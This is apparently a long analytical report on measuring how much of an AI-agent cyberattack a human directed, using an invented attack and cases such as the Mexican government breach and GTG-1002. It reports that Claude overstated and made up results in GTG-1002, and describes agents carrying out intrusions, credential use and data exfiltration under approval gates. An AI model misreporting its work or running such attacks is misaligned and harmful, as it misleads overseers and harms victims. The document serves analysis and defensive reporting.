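Security companies could describe the Mexican breach both as human-directed and as needing minimal direction because there is no agreed measure of human involvement. The operator's 1,088 prompts are a lot for nine victims but few compared with the 5,317 commands. There are at least six ways to measure a person's part in an attack, and depending on which is used, the model's share of the same attack can range from 0% to nearly 100%.

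### One invented attack, six measures

Suppose an agent attacks a company's network. It works for five hours and makes 500 tool calls, each of which is one use of a tool such as the command line. The operator acts six times and spends 12 minutes in all. (The attack and all its numbers are invented.)

| Agent's working time so far | What the operator does | Her time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Chooses the company | 3 minutes |
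| 50 minutes | Ends a run that is stuck and restarts the agent | 1 minute |
| 110 minutes | Approves exploiting a weakness | 2 minutes |
| 150 minutes | Gives a hint without which the agent would have failed | 3 minutes |
| 200 minutes | Approves using stolen passwords on other machines | 1 minute |
| 280 minutes | Approves copying a database | 2 minutes |

The operator chose the target before the start, so she made five interventions. The restart began a new run, so the attack consists of two runs.

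| Measure | Formula | Records it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's share of actions | Model's actions ÷ all actions | Every tool call and everything the operator did | 500 ÷ 506 = 98.8% |
| Model's share of working time | Model's time ÷ (model's time + operator's time) | Working times for both | 300 ÷ 312 = 96.2% |
| Intervention rate | Interventions ÷ runs, or ÷ hours | Every intervention, and a rule for what counts as one | 2.5 per run, or 1 per hour |
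| Longest stretch without intervention | Longest gap between interventions | The time of each intervention | 80 minutes |
| Model's share of consequential decisions | Model's consequential decisions ÷ all consequential decisions | A list of the decisions and who made each one | 0 ÷ 3 = 0% |
| Targets per operator | Targets ÷ operators | The number of targets and of people | 1 |

The fifth row covers the three decisions to escalate: to exploit the weakness, spread to other machines and copy the data.

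These results measure different kinds of involvement, so no single one is the true figure. The 98.8% describes who operated the tools, the 96.2% describes how the labour was divided, and the 0% describes who allowed the attack to become more serious. It would be honest for a company selling the agent to advertise the 98.8%, or for a prosecutor to cite the 0% in court.

### Is one command one decision?

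The agent's share of actions is the easiest measure to change without changing the operator's involvement. If a programmer rewrites the scaffold so that each tool call becomes four smaller ones, the agent makes 2,000 calls and its share rises to 99.7%. If the agent instead writes scripts that each do the work of ten calls, it makes 50 calls and its share falls to 89.3%. In every version, the operator chooses the same target, gives the same hint and approves the same three steps.

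Commands and decisions don't match up in either direction. A single decision to guess passwords can produce thousands of login attempts, while one script can contain several decisions, such as which machines to try and what to do when a login fails. An agent that wastes effort also raises its own share. Lassiter and Bent list a "loop rate" that measures repetition:

loop rate = 1 − (different actions ÷ all actions)

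If 200 of the 500 calls repeated earlier ones, the loop rate would be 40%. But excluding the repeats would lower the model's share only to 98.0% (300 of 306), because six human actions are few compared with either 500 or 300 calls.

A "granularity score", also in their survey, compares the agent's number of steps with a reference number:

score = 1 − |agent's steps − reference steps| ÷ the larger of the two

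With a reference of 125 steps, the invented attack scores 0.25 and the version with 2,000 calls scores 0.06, both below the suggested pass mark of 0.75. Readers could therefore use a low score as a warning that a scaffold splits work very finely, but someone has to choose the reference. The obvious choice is the steps a human expert would take, but Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Measuring Data Science Automation*, criticise evaluations that assume an AI system will do a task the way a person does. They borrow the example of lamplighters, whose work disappeared because of electric light rather than robots that climbed lampposts.

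Milestones avoid some of this trouble because each one counts once, however many commands it took to reach. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) measures progress by eleven milestones that cover a typical penetration test, and people check by hand which ones a system has reached. The study aims to minimize human help rather than measure it, but researchers could use the same milestones to record where help was necessary.

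In the Mexican breach, AI's share of the actions depends on which actions are counted. It is 83% if each prompt and each command counts as one action. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers, a figure that leaves out the prompts. If the 5,317 commands are that 75%, there were about 1,770 others. If the operator ran all of those himself, and the prompts count too, AI's share falls to 65%.

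### Time and attention

Splitting tool calls doesn't affect the share of working time, but the model's speed does. If a newer model did the same work in half the time and needed just as much help, its share would fall from 96.2% to 92.6% (150 of 162 minutes), and its longest stretch without intervention from 80 minutes to 40. Both measures therefore favor a slow model that repeats steps without making progress.

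The longest stretch without intervention comes closest to what autonomy has meant in robotics. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds on a definition from that field, the ability to operate "without a human operator for a protracted period of time". Like any maximum, this measure depends on the number of observations, so a thousand runs will probably include a longer stretch than ten runs of the same agent. The median gap, which is 50 minutes in the invented attack, is more stable. Neither figure shows whether the agent was achieving anything.

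The operator's time is harder to measure than the agent's. In the university test of ARTEMIS, Lin and colleagues counted the human professionals as active if they had typed within a three-minute window. Active time did not correlate with success. Screen recordings showed that some testers started scans and returned later for the results, while others explored by hand during theirs. The method would suit an agent's operator even less, since much of her work is reading. An operator who studied a report for twenty minutes before typing "yes" could be counted as active for three minutes or less.

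The agent's share of time also depends on whether watching counts as human involvement. The 12 minutes in the invented attack cover only what the operator did. If she also watched the agent for the whole five hours, she spent 312 minutes on the attack and the agent spent 300, which lowers the agent's share from 96% to 49%. Both figures are correct, but only 96% would apply to an operator who left the room.

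The number of targets per operator also depends on whether she has to watch each agent. If she does, she can run only one attack at a time. Otherwise, each attack lasts 312 minutes and needs 12 minutes from her, so in theory she could run 312 ÷ 12 = 26 at once. This is the inverse of her 3.8% share of the time, so any error in that share would also affect this figure. It is an upper limit, because some agents will need her at the same moment and have to wait, and she would need time to reorient herself when switching between networks.

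Dividing the actual number of targets by the number of operators avoids these assumptions, but the ratio is a poor measure of how easy the work was. In Check Point's account of the Mexican breach, one operator attacked nine agencies over roughly seven weeks, but he may have worked long hours. The ratio also counts targets where the attack failed. GTG-1002 had about 30 targets and succeeded against only a handful.

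### What counts as an intervention

*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how researchers build and evaluate agents, gives two formulas for *N* tasks:

intervention rate = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) ÷ N

interventions per step = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) ÷ (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N)

*H* is the number of interventions in a task and *T* is the number of steps. The survey doesn't define the lowercase *h*. It could be 1 for any task in which someone intervened and 0 for the rest, or it could be a count of interventions. If an agent completes nine tasks alone and needs 20 interventions in the tenth, the intervention rate is 10% under the 1-or-0 definition and two per task if *h* is a count.

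The invented attack has 5 interventions in 500 steps, or 0.01 per step. Splitting each tool call into four would raise the count to 2,000 steps and lower the rate to 0.0025.

The survey counts manual approvals, corrections and rollbacks (undoing something the agent did) as interventions. By this rule, the AutoPentest runs had an intervention for almost every shell command. Henke, however, wrote that the agents worked "autonomously without a human in the loop", apart from a person starting the test and checking shell commands for safety. He has a point, because an approval that the operator was always going to give affects only the timing, whereas a refusal or correction changes what the agent does next. Counting approvals, refusals and corrections separately preserves this difference.

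*AI Agent Systems* presents the intervention rate as a safety measure, but the rate is hard to interpret that way. A low rate can mean that the agent behaved well or that nobody was paying attention. Adding an approval gate for dangerous commands raises the rate but may well make the system safer.

Some security papers use "intervention" to mean something other than human involvement. In *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), it means a change to the agent's memory. The paper tests an older version of PentestGPT that relies on an operator and a newer one that runs by itself, each with and without this change. The operator's role is covered separately, in the description of the older version. Whenever a step needed a graphical program, the operator told the model what was on the screen. A reader comparing "intervention" results across papers could easily mistake a software change for human action.

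The most careful count comes from outside security. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li et al., 2026) describes a research agent that spent several weeks studying how zinc and copper atoms arrange themselves on the surface of a catalyst. The agent made 13,679 tool calls and people intervened 16 times, so the model's share of actions was 99.9%. People were allowed to intervene only by messaging the agent or by approving or rejecting a proposal, not by editing files, and the software logged both kinds of intervention.

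| Type of intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Setting the research question | 1 |
| Correcting a technical fault | 3 |
| Restricting the method | 1 |
| Changing the goal | 2 |
| Approving a step or settling a question the agent had raised | 9 |

This breakdown is far more useful than the 99.9%, but it still depends on how the researchers grouped events. One of the nine approvals covers both choosing a research proposal and signing off on the detailed plan. Another extends the whole study to a second type of alloy, while a third merely accepts some calculations that had levelled off without fully converging, yet each counts as one approval. Fei and colleagues also include the initial question, which comes before the run and so would not be an intervention by the definition used here.

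### How much weight a decision deserves

The 0% in the invented attack depends on treating only three decisions as consequential. The agent also chose which weakness to exploit and which machine to enter next. Counting those two choices as well, along with the operator's choice of target, her hint and her restart, brings the total to eight decisions, of which the agent made two, or 25%. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may find it hard to tell in advance which of its actions are consequential and need approval. Researchers have an easier job because they know how the attack ended, but that knowledge biases their judgment. For example, they would consider looking in a shared folder routine unless the password turned out to be there.

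Weights seem to offer a way out. Each decision gets a number for its importance, and the model's share becomes:

total weight of the model's decisions ÷ total weight of all decisions

Lassiter and Bent describe a scale researchers use to rate the severity of an agent's rule violations, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If the choice of target, the hint and the permission to copy the database each get 1, the other two approvals get 0.5 each and the restart gets 0.25, the operator's total is 4.25. The agent's two important choices might get 0.5 each. The other 498 tool calls also need a weight, even if it is zero.

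| Weight of each routine call | Model's share |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 58% |
| 0 | 19% |

All three versions give the main decisions the same relative importance. The result depends almost entirely on the weight chosen for the unimportant ones, and there is no obvious way to show that 0.01 is better than zero.

Researchers can avoid choosing weights by measuring how much the chance of success falls when they remove a contribution. For hints, this drop is the assistance gap. These drops can't always be treated as shares of the success, because more than one contribution may be indispensable. In the hypothetical attack, removing either the hint or the agent causes failure, so each accounts for 100% of the success and the total is 200%.

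An approval can also matter a great deal without affecting whether the attack succeeds. Suppose an operator would have approved any request. Software that always says yes would have produced the same result, so by this test she contributed nothing. But if she authorised the copying of a database, most people would hold her responsible for it. How much a decision helped the attack and how much harm it permitted therefore need separate weights.

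It may be unclear who made a decision. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* quotes Curtis Simpson of Gambit Security as saying that ChatGPT's reports specified "exactly which internal targets to attack next". If the operator followed them, the model chose the targets and he approved them. Similarly, if the agent in the invented attack proposed all three escalations, its share of those decisions is 0% when counted by approval and 100% when counted by proposal. Recording who proposed and who approved each decision is more informative than either percentage.

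### Preparation and standing instructions

All the figures so far leave out the work of building the scaffold. Suppose this took 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, and the operator uses the scaffold on *n* targets that each go like the invented attack. The model's share of time is then:

300 ÷ (300 + 12 + 2,400 ÷ n)

| Targets | Preparation per target | Model's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 minutes | 11% |
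| 10 | 240 minutes | 54% |
| 100 | 24 minutes | 89% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 minutes | 95% |

The share rises from 11% towards 96% as the number of targets grows, even though the agent and the operator do exactly the same thing at each target. An investigator who stops the campaign after ten targets will report 54%, although the attacker may have planned to attack a thousand. An operator who downloads a free scaffold that thousands of others use spends almost no time on it, but its developers may have spent years building it.

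A measure of how much human work a campaign took should include preparation, but an estimate of how quickly the attacker could add another victim should count only the 12 minutes that recur.

Fei and colleagues make this distinction with a formula:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap counts interventions that build lasting capability, and H_run counts the oversight that every project needs. In Fei and colleagues' study, people corrected three technical faults and restricted one method. Each of these four corrections became a stored instruction, and none of the problems came back. The other 12 interventions count toward H_run, which the researchers consider the "authentic metric" of autonomy because the burden of the four corrections should approach zero over many projects.

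That is reasonable as a forecast, but it is based on only one project. A different material could bring new faults and require new corrections. The formula is also less suitable for describing what happened, because the agent needed the four corrections to finish this project. A description of how much help it had should give all 16.

Standing instructions, including stored corrections, can remove interventions from the count, as they did in the second run on the practice machine. If the operator in the invented attack added her hint to the instructions and permitted all three escalations in advance, a similar attack that needed no restart would have no interventions instead of five.

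But advance permission leaves more decisions to the agent than approval during the attack does. When the operator approved the use of stolen passwords in the first attack, she could see which passwords the agent had found and where it would try them. If she writes beforehand that it may use any password it finds, the agent makes those choices. The agent therefore has more freedom in the second attack, but the drop from five interventions to zero makes the increase look larger than it is.

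It makes sense to leave standing instructions out of the intervention count but list them beside it. Their content matters more than their length. "Check for default passwords" would help against almost any target and resembles part of the scaffold, whereas "The password is in the shared folder" helps against one target and is a hint given before the run.

### What researchers and investigators can measure

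In a controlled test, researchers can record every measure in the table if they fix the rules before they start. They can also run the same attack again with less help, which is impossible in a real campaign. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" based on this idea. An agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on, and keeps a log of the help. The result is the smallest amount of involvement the agent needs to pass.

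This measures the help an agent needs. An intervention count measures the help it got, which may include interruptions by an anxious operator when the agent would have managed alone. The drawback is that a weak agent may have to go through five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting with the amount of help the agent will probably need and adjusting from there.

Reporting results at several levels of human help would also fill a gap in current testing. Testini and colleagues argue that evaluations should consider both the quality of the result and the human labour behind it. They found that most data science evaluations covered either an assistant that follows a person's plan or an agent that works entirely alone, with little in between. The intermediate levels matter for security because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that needs one simple approval to do something risky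 is about as risky as one that needs none.

In a real campaign, the AI company sees only the messages that reach its model, and the victim sees only the commands that reach its systems. The attacker's own servers may hold records of both. Check Point Research contrasts GTG-1002, which was visible only through Anthropic's monitoring, with the Mexican breach, where investigators recovered the operator's prompts along with the commands.

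| Measure | In a controlled test | In a real campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions | Exact, once researchers define an action | Possible from recovered logs, but sensitive to what counts |
| Share of time | Exact for the agent, and good for the operator with screen recordings | A wide range at best |
| Intervention rate | Exact, and divisible by type | A minimum, since some interventions leave no trace |
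| Longest stretch | Exact | A maximum, since an unseen intervention could only shorten it |
| Share of decisions | Good, with a list of decisions fixed in advance | Partial, from messages that approve or redirect |
| Targets per operator | Only if the test gives one person several targets | Targets are often known, the number of operators less often |

Investigators can sometimes infer human involvement from indirect signs. Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure rests partly on the pace of GTG-1002's requests. Anthropic also noticed that far more data went into Claude than text came out, and took this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read. This is good evidence of the kind of work Claude was doing, but it can't be converted into a percentage of human involvement, because the ratio of input to output would be nearly the same whether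 an operator read one short summary or none.

Even counting an operator's prompts is difficult, because a scaffold also sends messages to the model, and these can look the same as a person's messages in the company's records. Timing identifies some of the scaffold's messages, since nobody types several requests a second. But a message that arrives two minutes after the previous one could have come from the scaffold or the operator, and assigning all such messages to the operator would overstate how closely that person was directing the attack.

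## Autonomy levels and what a report should disclose

Many descriptions of AI-assisted attacks give the system an autonomy level instead of counting operator interventions. The level ranks the system by how much it does without people. Levels are easy to quote, but two published scales can rank the same attack quite differently.

### Levels by task

Mayoral-Vilches adapted his scale from SAE J3016, the standard that ranks cars from no automation to full self-driving. His scale covers planning, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them, and mitigating them.

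| Level | Tasks the system performs | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No tools | None | Everything, without even a terminal | None in practice |
| 1: Manual tools | None of the four by itself | Make every decision | Metasploit, a toolkit of exploits |
| 2: LLM-assisted | Planning | Supervise and carry out every action | PentestGPT |
| 3: Semi-automated | Planning, scanning, exploiting | Handle unusual cases, validation and mitigation | AutoPT, VulnBot |
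| 4: Cybersecurity AIs | All four | Oversee the system | CAI |
| 5: Autonomous | All four, in all conditions | Nothing | None yet |

Levels 4 and 5 cover the same tasks but differ in how much oversight the system needs and in which conditions it works. Mayoral-Vilches adds two rules. A system that has to wait for a human click ranks at Level 3 at most, and any point at which a person can veto an action rules out Level 5, even if that person only reviews the work afterwards. The first rule limits AutoPentest to Level 3 because of its default prompt before each shell command, although switching the prompt off would not change the agent itself.

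The scale suits security testing, where the client wants the weaknesses fixed. It works badly for intrusion campaigns, because an intruder has little reason to repair the victim's systems. If tasks alone decide the level, a campaign can't rank above Level 3, however little its operators do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would stay at Level 3, even though nobody directed the attack.

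In the table, he ranks CAI, his own company's framework, highest among existing systems, but in the text he writes only that it "aims for" Level 4.

### Levels by role

Feng and colleagues rank agents by what the user still has to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user controls it |
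|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, or suggests ways to help | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work or takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and acts, but asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback, perhaps with no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Gives or refuses what the agent requests |
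| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the log and can only switch the agent off |

"Operator" has a narrower meaning here than the person who runs an AI system, who could have any of these roles.

An agent with the same model and tools could work at any of the five autonomy levels. Suppose it finds a password during a penetration test. At Level 1, it waits for the tester to decide what to do with it. At Level 2, she might try the password on one server while the agent tries it on another. At Level 3, the agent asks her which servers matter most to the client. At Level 4, it picks a server and asks for permission to log in. At Level 5, it logs in without asking, and she finds out from the log.

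Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent. In a scaffold where one agent assigns tasks to others, the "approver" may therefore be a model, and readers of a report that gives only the autonomy level can't tell whether a person approved anything.

### Three cases on both scales

The placements below are approximate, and apart from PentestGPT's Level 2 they don't come from the scales' authors.

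| Case | Level by task | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT in 2023, ordinary use | 2 | Collaborator |
| PentestGPT in 2023, with a tester who only copied commands | 2 | None fits |
| GTG-1002, most of the attack | 3 | Approver |
| GTG-1002, when operators questioned a result | 3 | Consultant |
| GTG-20006, work inside victims' networks | None fits | Operator |
| GTG-20006, phishing workflows | About 3 | Closest to consultant |
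| GTG-20006, scheduled copying of cloud files | 1, if ordinary software did it | Closest to observer |

An ordinary PentestGPT user could change the plan as well as carry it out, which makes her a collaborator. But a tester who only copied commands doesn't fit any role on the role scale, because users who do more of the work on that scale also have more control over decisions.

Labels for the same tool also vary. In *CAI Fluency*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues use PentestGPT as an example of human-AI partnership, a category that covers Levels 2 to 4. They may still consider it a Level 2 tool, but a reader of that paper could reasonably cite a higher level.

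For GTG-1002, the tasks and the required approvals both point to Level 3 on the first scale, while "approver" is Level 4 on the second. Reporting either number without naming the scale would be correct but would mislead readers who knew the other scale.

GTG-20006 is harder to place. Inside victims' networks, people made the targeting decisions and Claude ran the commands. On the task scale, every system that exploits weaknesses also does the planning, so no level describes this arrangement. If the group's scheduled jobs were ordinary scripts, they belong near the bottom of the task scale, with other traditional tools, but near the top when judged by the person's role. However, Feng and colleagues wouldn't count a plain script as an AI agent.

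### Is it autonomous or only automated?

Mayoral-Vilches explains that robotics distinguishes automated machines, which carry out predefined tasks without help, from autonomous machines, which adapt to situations their designers never programmed. A traditional web scanner is automated because it crawls a site and flags whatever matches a known flaw. An AI agent can choose a promising part of the site, write an exploit for it and interpret the result. A system that runs unattended is therefore not necessarily autonomous, and Mayoral-Vilches accuses vendors of applying the word "autonomous" to scanners that only follow fixed rules.

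He applies the criticism to XBOW's more adaptive system too, because XBOW's staff designed the prompts, built the tools and reviewed the findings. XBOW also uses automatic validators, one of which, for example, opens a page in a browser to see whether an injected script runs. But he considers these scripted tests, which reduce false reports but can't judge an unfamiliar case. He credits XBOW's results to people using a powerful assistant.

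Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer who adds an approval gate makes an agent less autonomous in use, but no less able to adapt. HackerOne's rules required human review of XBOW's reports regardless of their quality, so the review doesn't prove that the system needed it. Supervisors also read human testers' reports, and that doesn't make the testers merely automated.

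The fact that a person had to approve an action doesn't show whether the system could have done it alone. Finding out requires removing the person and checking whether the results hold up. Nobody has published such a test for GTG-1002's framework, and in the university test of ARTEMIS, people still had to weed out invalid reports. Calling an agent "autonomous" doesn't make clear whether it adapts or whether it can finish without help, which are separate questions.

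Forecasts of fully autonomous attacks also depend on how autonomy is defined. Google's threat researchers expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of 16 November 2026, or between February and May 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. If an attack doesn't count when its operator could have vetoed a single step, the forecast may fail even if agents do all the work. The forecast is much easier to meet if an attack only has to run from start to finish without a message from its operator.

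### What each party can see

A model provider sees only what passes through its model, and a victim sees only what reaches its own systems, so neither has a full record of the operator's decisions. When an attacker uses two companies' models, as in the Mexican breach, each provider sees even less.

Victims can sometimes identify the intruder's tool. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google found that attacks using ARTEX, a framework in which sub-agents plan and carry out several phases of an attack, leave recognisable traces. Investigators can identify the software from those traces, but not whether the operator approved every step or left it to run unattended.

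Combining the two records would help, but different organisations hold them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes this division for agents that an outside vendor hosts. The vendor has the record of the agent's steps, and the affected company has the logs of its own accounts and cloud services. The piece recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim that needs evidence. That is sensible for GTG-1002's records too, because Claude wrote them and often overstated what it had achieved.

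Delays make the records harder to match. In one of the piece's examples, OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. That incident involved an AI company's own agent, not a criminal's, but in either case a victim that deletes its logs after 60 days would have lost the evidence by then.

Some information is withheld on purpose. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned on 30 November 2026 that it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used agent frameworks. It didn't say how many or name the federal agencies affected, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Naming a victim can attract more attackers, and a provider that explained how it distinguishes an operator's messages from a scaffold's would help attackers disguise them. These are good reasons to withhold names and detection methods, but they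 rarely apply to the number of approvals.

### Who gains from which description

An AI company that reports a highly autonomous attack advertises the strength of its model and the quality of its monitoring. It also admits that its safeguards failed, which gives it a reason to emphasise the human attacker's role. Mayoral-Vilches accuses some providers of playing down what their models can do in security.

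Companies that sell testing tools want to impress investors, and "fully autonomous" is a better pitch than "supervised". XBOW raised $75 million and its competitor Horizon3.ai raised $100 million. When a client worries about damage, a company may stress human review instead. Researchers can attract more attention with an unassisted success than with an assisted one. Mayoral-Vilches has interests on both sides, since his company benefits if buyers distrust competitors' claims of autonomy and also if they believe CAI is the most advanced system available. These incentives are a reason to ask for the figures behind a description, though they don't make it false.

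### The gap in ATT&CK

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue gives every attack technique an ID. Guru and colleagues mapped 13,873 observations from the 832 banned accounts to version 18 of the catalogue. All of them fitted existing entries, but the catalogue had no ID for an agent that chains a whole attack together, changes direction partway through or acts without human intervention.

MITRE's own entry on GTG-1002, for example, has IDs for scanning, creating a hidden account and logging in with stolen passwords, but only the introductory summary mentions that agents coordinated all of these. An attack in which a person typed every command could have produced almost the same list of IDs.

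ATT&CK has since changed with version 19, which came out on 28 April 2026, before Guru and colleagues published their analysis in June. According to a change log from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the new "Generate Content" technique covers material that attackers write or produce with AI, and refers to a separate technique for querying public AI services. MITRE applies "Generate Content" to the notes that Claude wrote for GTG-1002. Both techniques describe what an attacker uses AI for, but not how many decisions the attacker leaves to it.

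Version 20 of ATT&CK followed on 13 October 2026. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry on the Mexican breach. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks now has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, up from 222 and 475 in the April edition. This net increase of nine matches the number of additions counted in Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide that names AI prompt injection as one of them. ATT&CK now covers more uses of AI, but neither MITRE's summary nor the guide mentions an entry for agents that run whole attacks, so it isn't clear that MITRE has closed the gap.

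Recording whether a human or an AI chose a step may not require a new MITRE technique. According to CISA's alert, as quoted by MeriTalk, agent frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques. Defenders need the same protection against a stolen password whoever chose to use it. But an investigator comparing campaigns needs to know who chose, and could record that as a property of each step. Guru and colleagues propose something similar, with new categories that cut across the existing techniques, and say that Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

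MITRE already classifies some behaviour by the attacker's intent as well as the technical action. In version 19 of ATT&CK, it split the defence evasion category in two according to intent, as Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains. Intent is at least as hard to see in network traffic as whether a human or the AI made a decision.

### Why a risk score of 100 doesn't mean 100% autonomous

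Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) runs from 0 to 100, and GTG-1002 received the maximum. The score combines three signals: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. None of these measures how many hints or approvals the human operator gave, or how many hours the model ran unsupervised.

The formula adds the signals because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally gets a coding agent to produce a self-spreading exploit. The user has no harmful intent, but Anthropic still wants the case to stand out. Adding the signals is sensible for deciding which cases to investigate first, but it also means that a dangerous group with one well-made program could score the same as a less dangerous group that left agents running all night.

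Autonomy probably affects the score indirectly, through the model's contribution, but readers can't infer the amount of human involvement from the total. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, but that group could include attackers who directed every movement.

### Certificates, common tests and full logs

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", the arguments and evidence that it stays at or below a given level. The body runs its own tests and issues the certificate or asks for changes. The certificate applies only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a significant change to any of these requires renewal.

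A certificate could help a company choose a testing product. But a penetration tester uses the agent on a different network for every client, and it is unclear how different a network must be before the certificate no longer applies. Many products also let the user switch approvals off, so the certified maximum autonomy level would be a poor guide to how a careful tester uses them. Criminals won't apply for certificates, and they can build a new scaffold around a certified agent.

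The test that Feng and colleagues suggest, which adds human help until the agent succeeds often enough, also mixes capability into a scale that is supposed to measure autonomy separately. An agent designed to run alone but too weak to complete the tasks would receive a lower autonomy level than a stronger agent with the same design.

Lassiter and Bent offer the Agent Compendium, a public collection of criteria, metrics and benchmarks for evaluating agents, in which autonomy is one of five dimensions. They also describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks using the same software and analyses their logs for shortcuts. Both can make evaluations easier to compare, but neither is a checklist of what people did during an attack. A researcher could choose a metric from the compendium without mentioning that someone had given the agent a hint.

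Mayoral-Vilches wants complete, reproducible logs, including the agent's reasoning and the output of any validators. He criticizes companies for publishing edited accounts without the raw commands. Full logs are the best evidence of an attack on a practice machine, but logs from a client or victim may contain passwords, personal data and working exploits. A report on a real network therefore needs facts that its publisher can disclose without revealing that material.

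### Seven facts to report

The difficulties above suggest a short list. None of the items requires a victim's name or a working exploit.

1. **Attempts:** how many targets and runs there were, including failed and abandoned ones, and how many succeeded.
2. **Preparation:** what people built or wrote beforehand, and whether any of it was specific to the target.
3. **Gates:** where the software waited for a person, and whether the operator could switch this off.
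4. **Interventions:** how many hints, corrections, approvals, refusals and restarts there were, counted separately.
5. **Decisions:** who proposed and who approved the choice of target, exploitation, lateral movement and exfiltration.
6. **Validation:** how many results the agent claimed, how many were false and who checked.
7. **Basis:** which records the publisher could see, and what any percentage is a percentage of.

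For GTG-1002, Anthropic has published something on every item, but no item is complete.

| Fact | Published | Missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 30 targets and a "handful" of confirmed intrusions | Runs per target and abandoned attacks | Anthropic, for runs that used Claude |
| Preparation | People chose the targets and built the framework | Hours spent and the standing instructions | The attackers for the hours, Anthropic for instructions sent to Claude |
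| Gates | Approvals before exploitation, use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data | Whether the attack could have continued without them | The attackers, or someone who tested the framework |
| Interventions | "Perhaps 4-6" critical decisions per target, and an example of a questioned result | Numbers of hints, refusals and restarts | Anthropic |
| Decisions | People selected the targets and approved steps that Claude had prepared | How often they changed or rejected Claude's proposals | Anthropic, where they did so through Claude |
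| Validation | Claude overstated results and made some up, so people had to check | The number of false claims and how people found them | Anthropic in part, the attackers in full |
| Basis | 80 to 90% of "tactical" work, estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of activity | The unit, the list of tasks and an allowance for work outside Claude | Anthropic for the unit and the list |

Much of the missing information should be in Anthropic's own records. Anthropic could publish some of it, such as the number of refused requests, without identifying a victim or revealing how it found the group. Even if Anthropic can't count the operators' messages exactly, a range and a sentence on how it separated them from the scaffold's messages would be enough to distinguish operators who often overruled Claude from operators who approved whatever it proposed.
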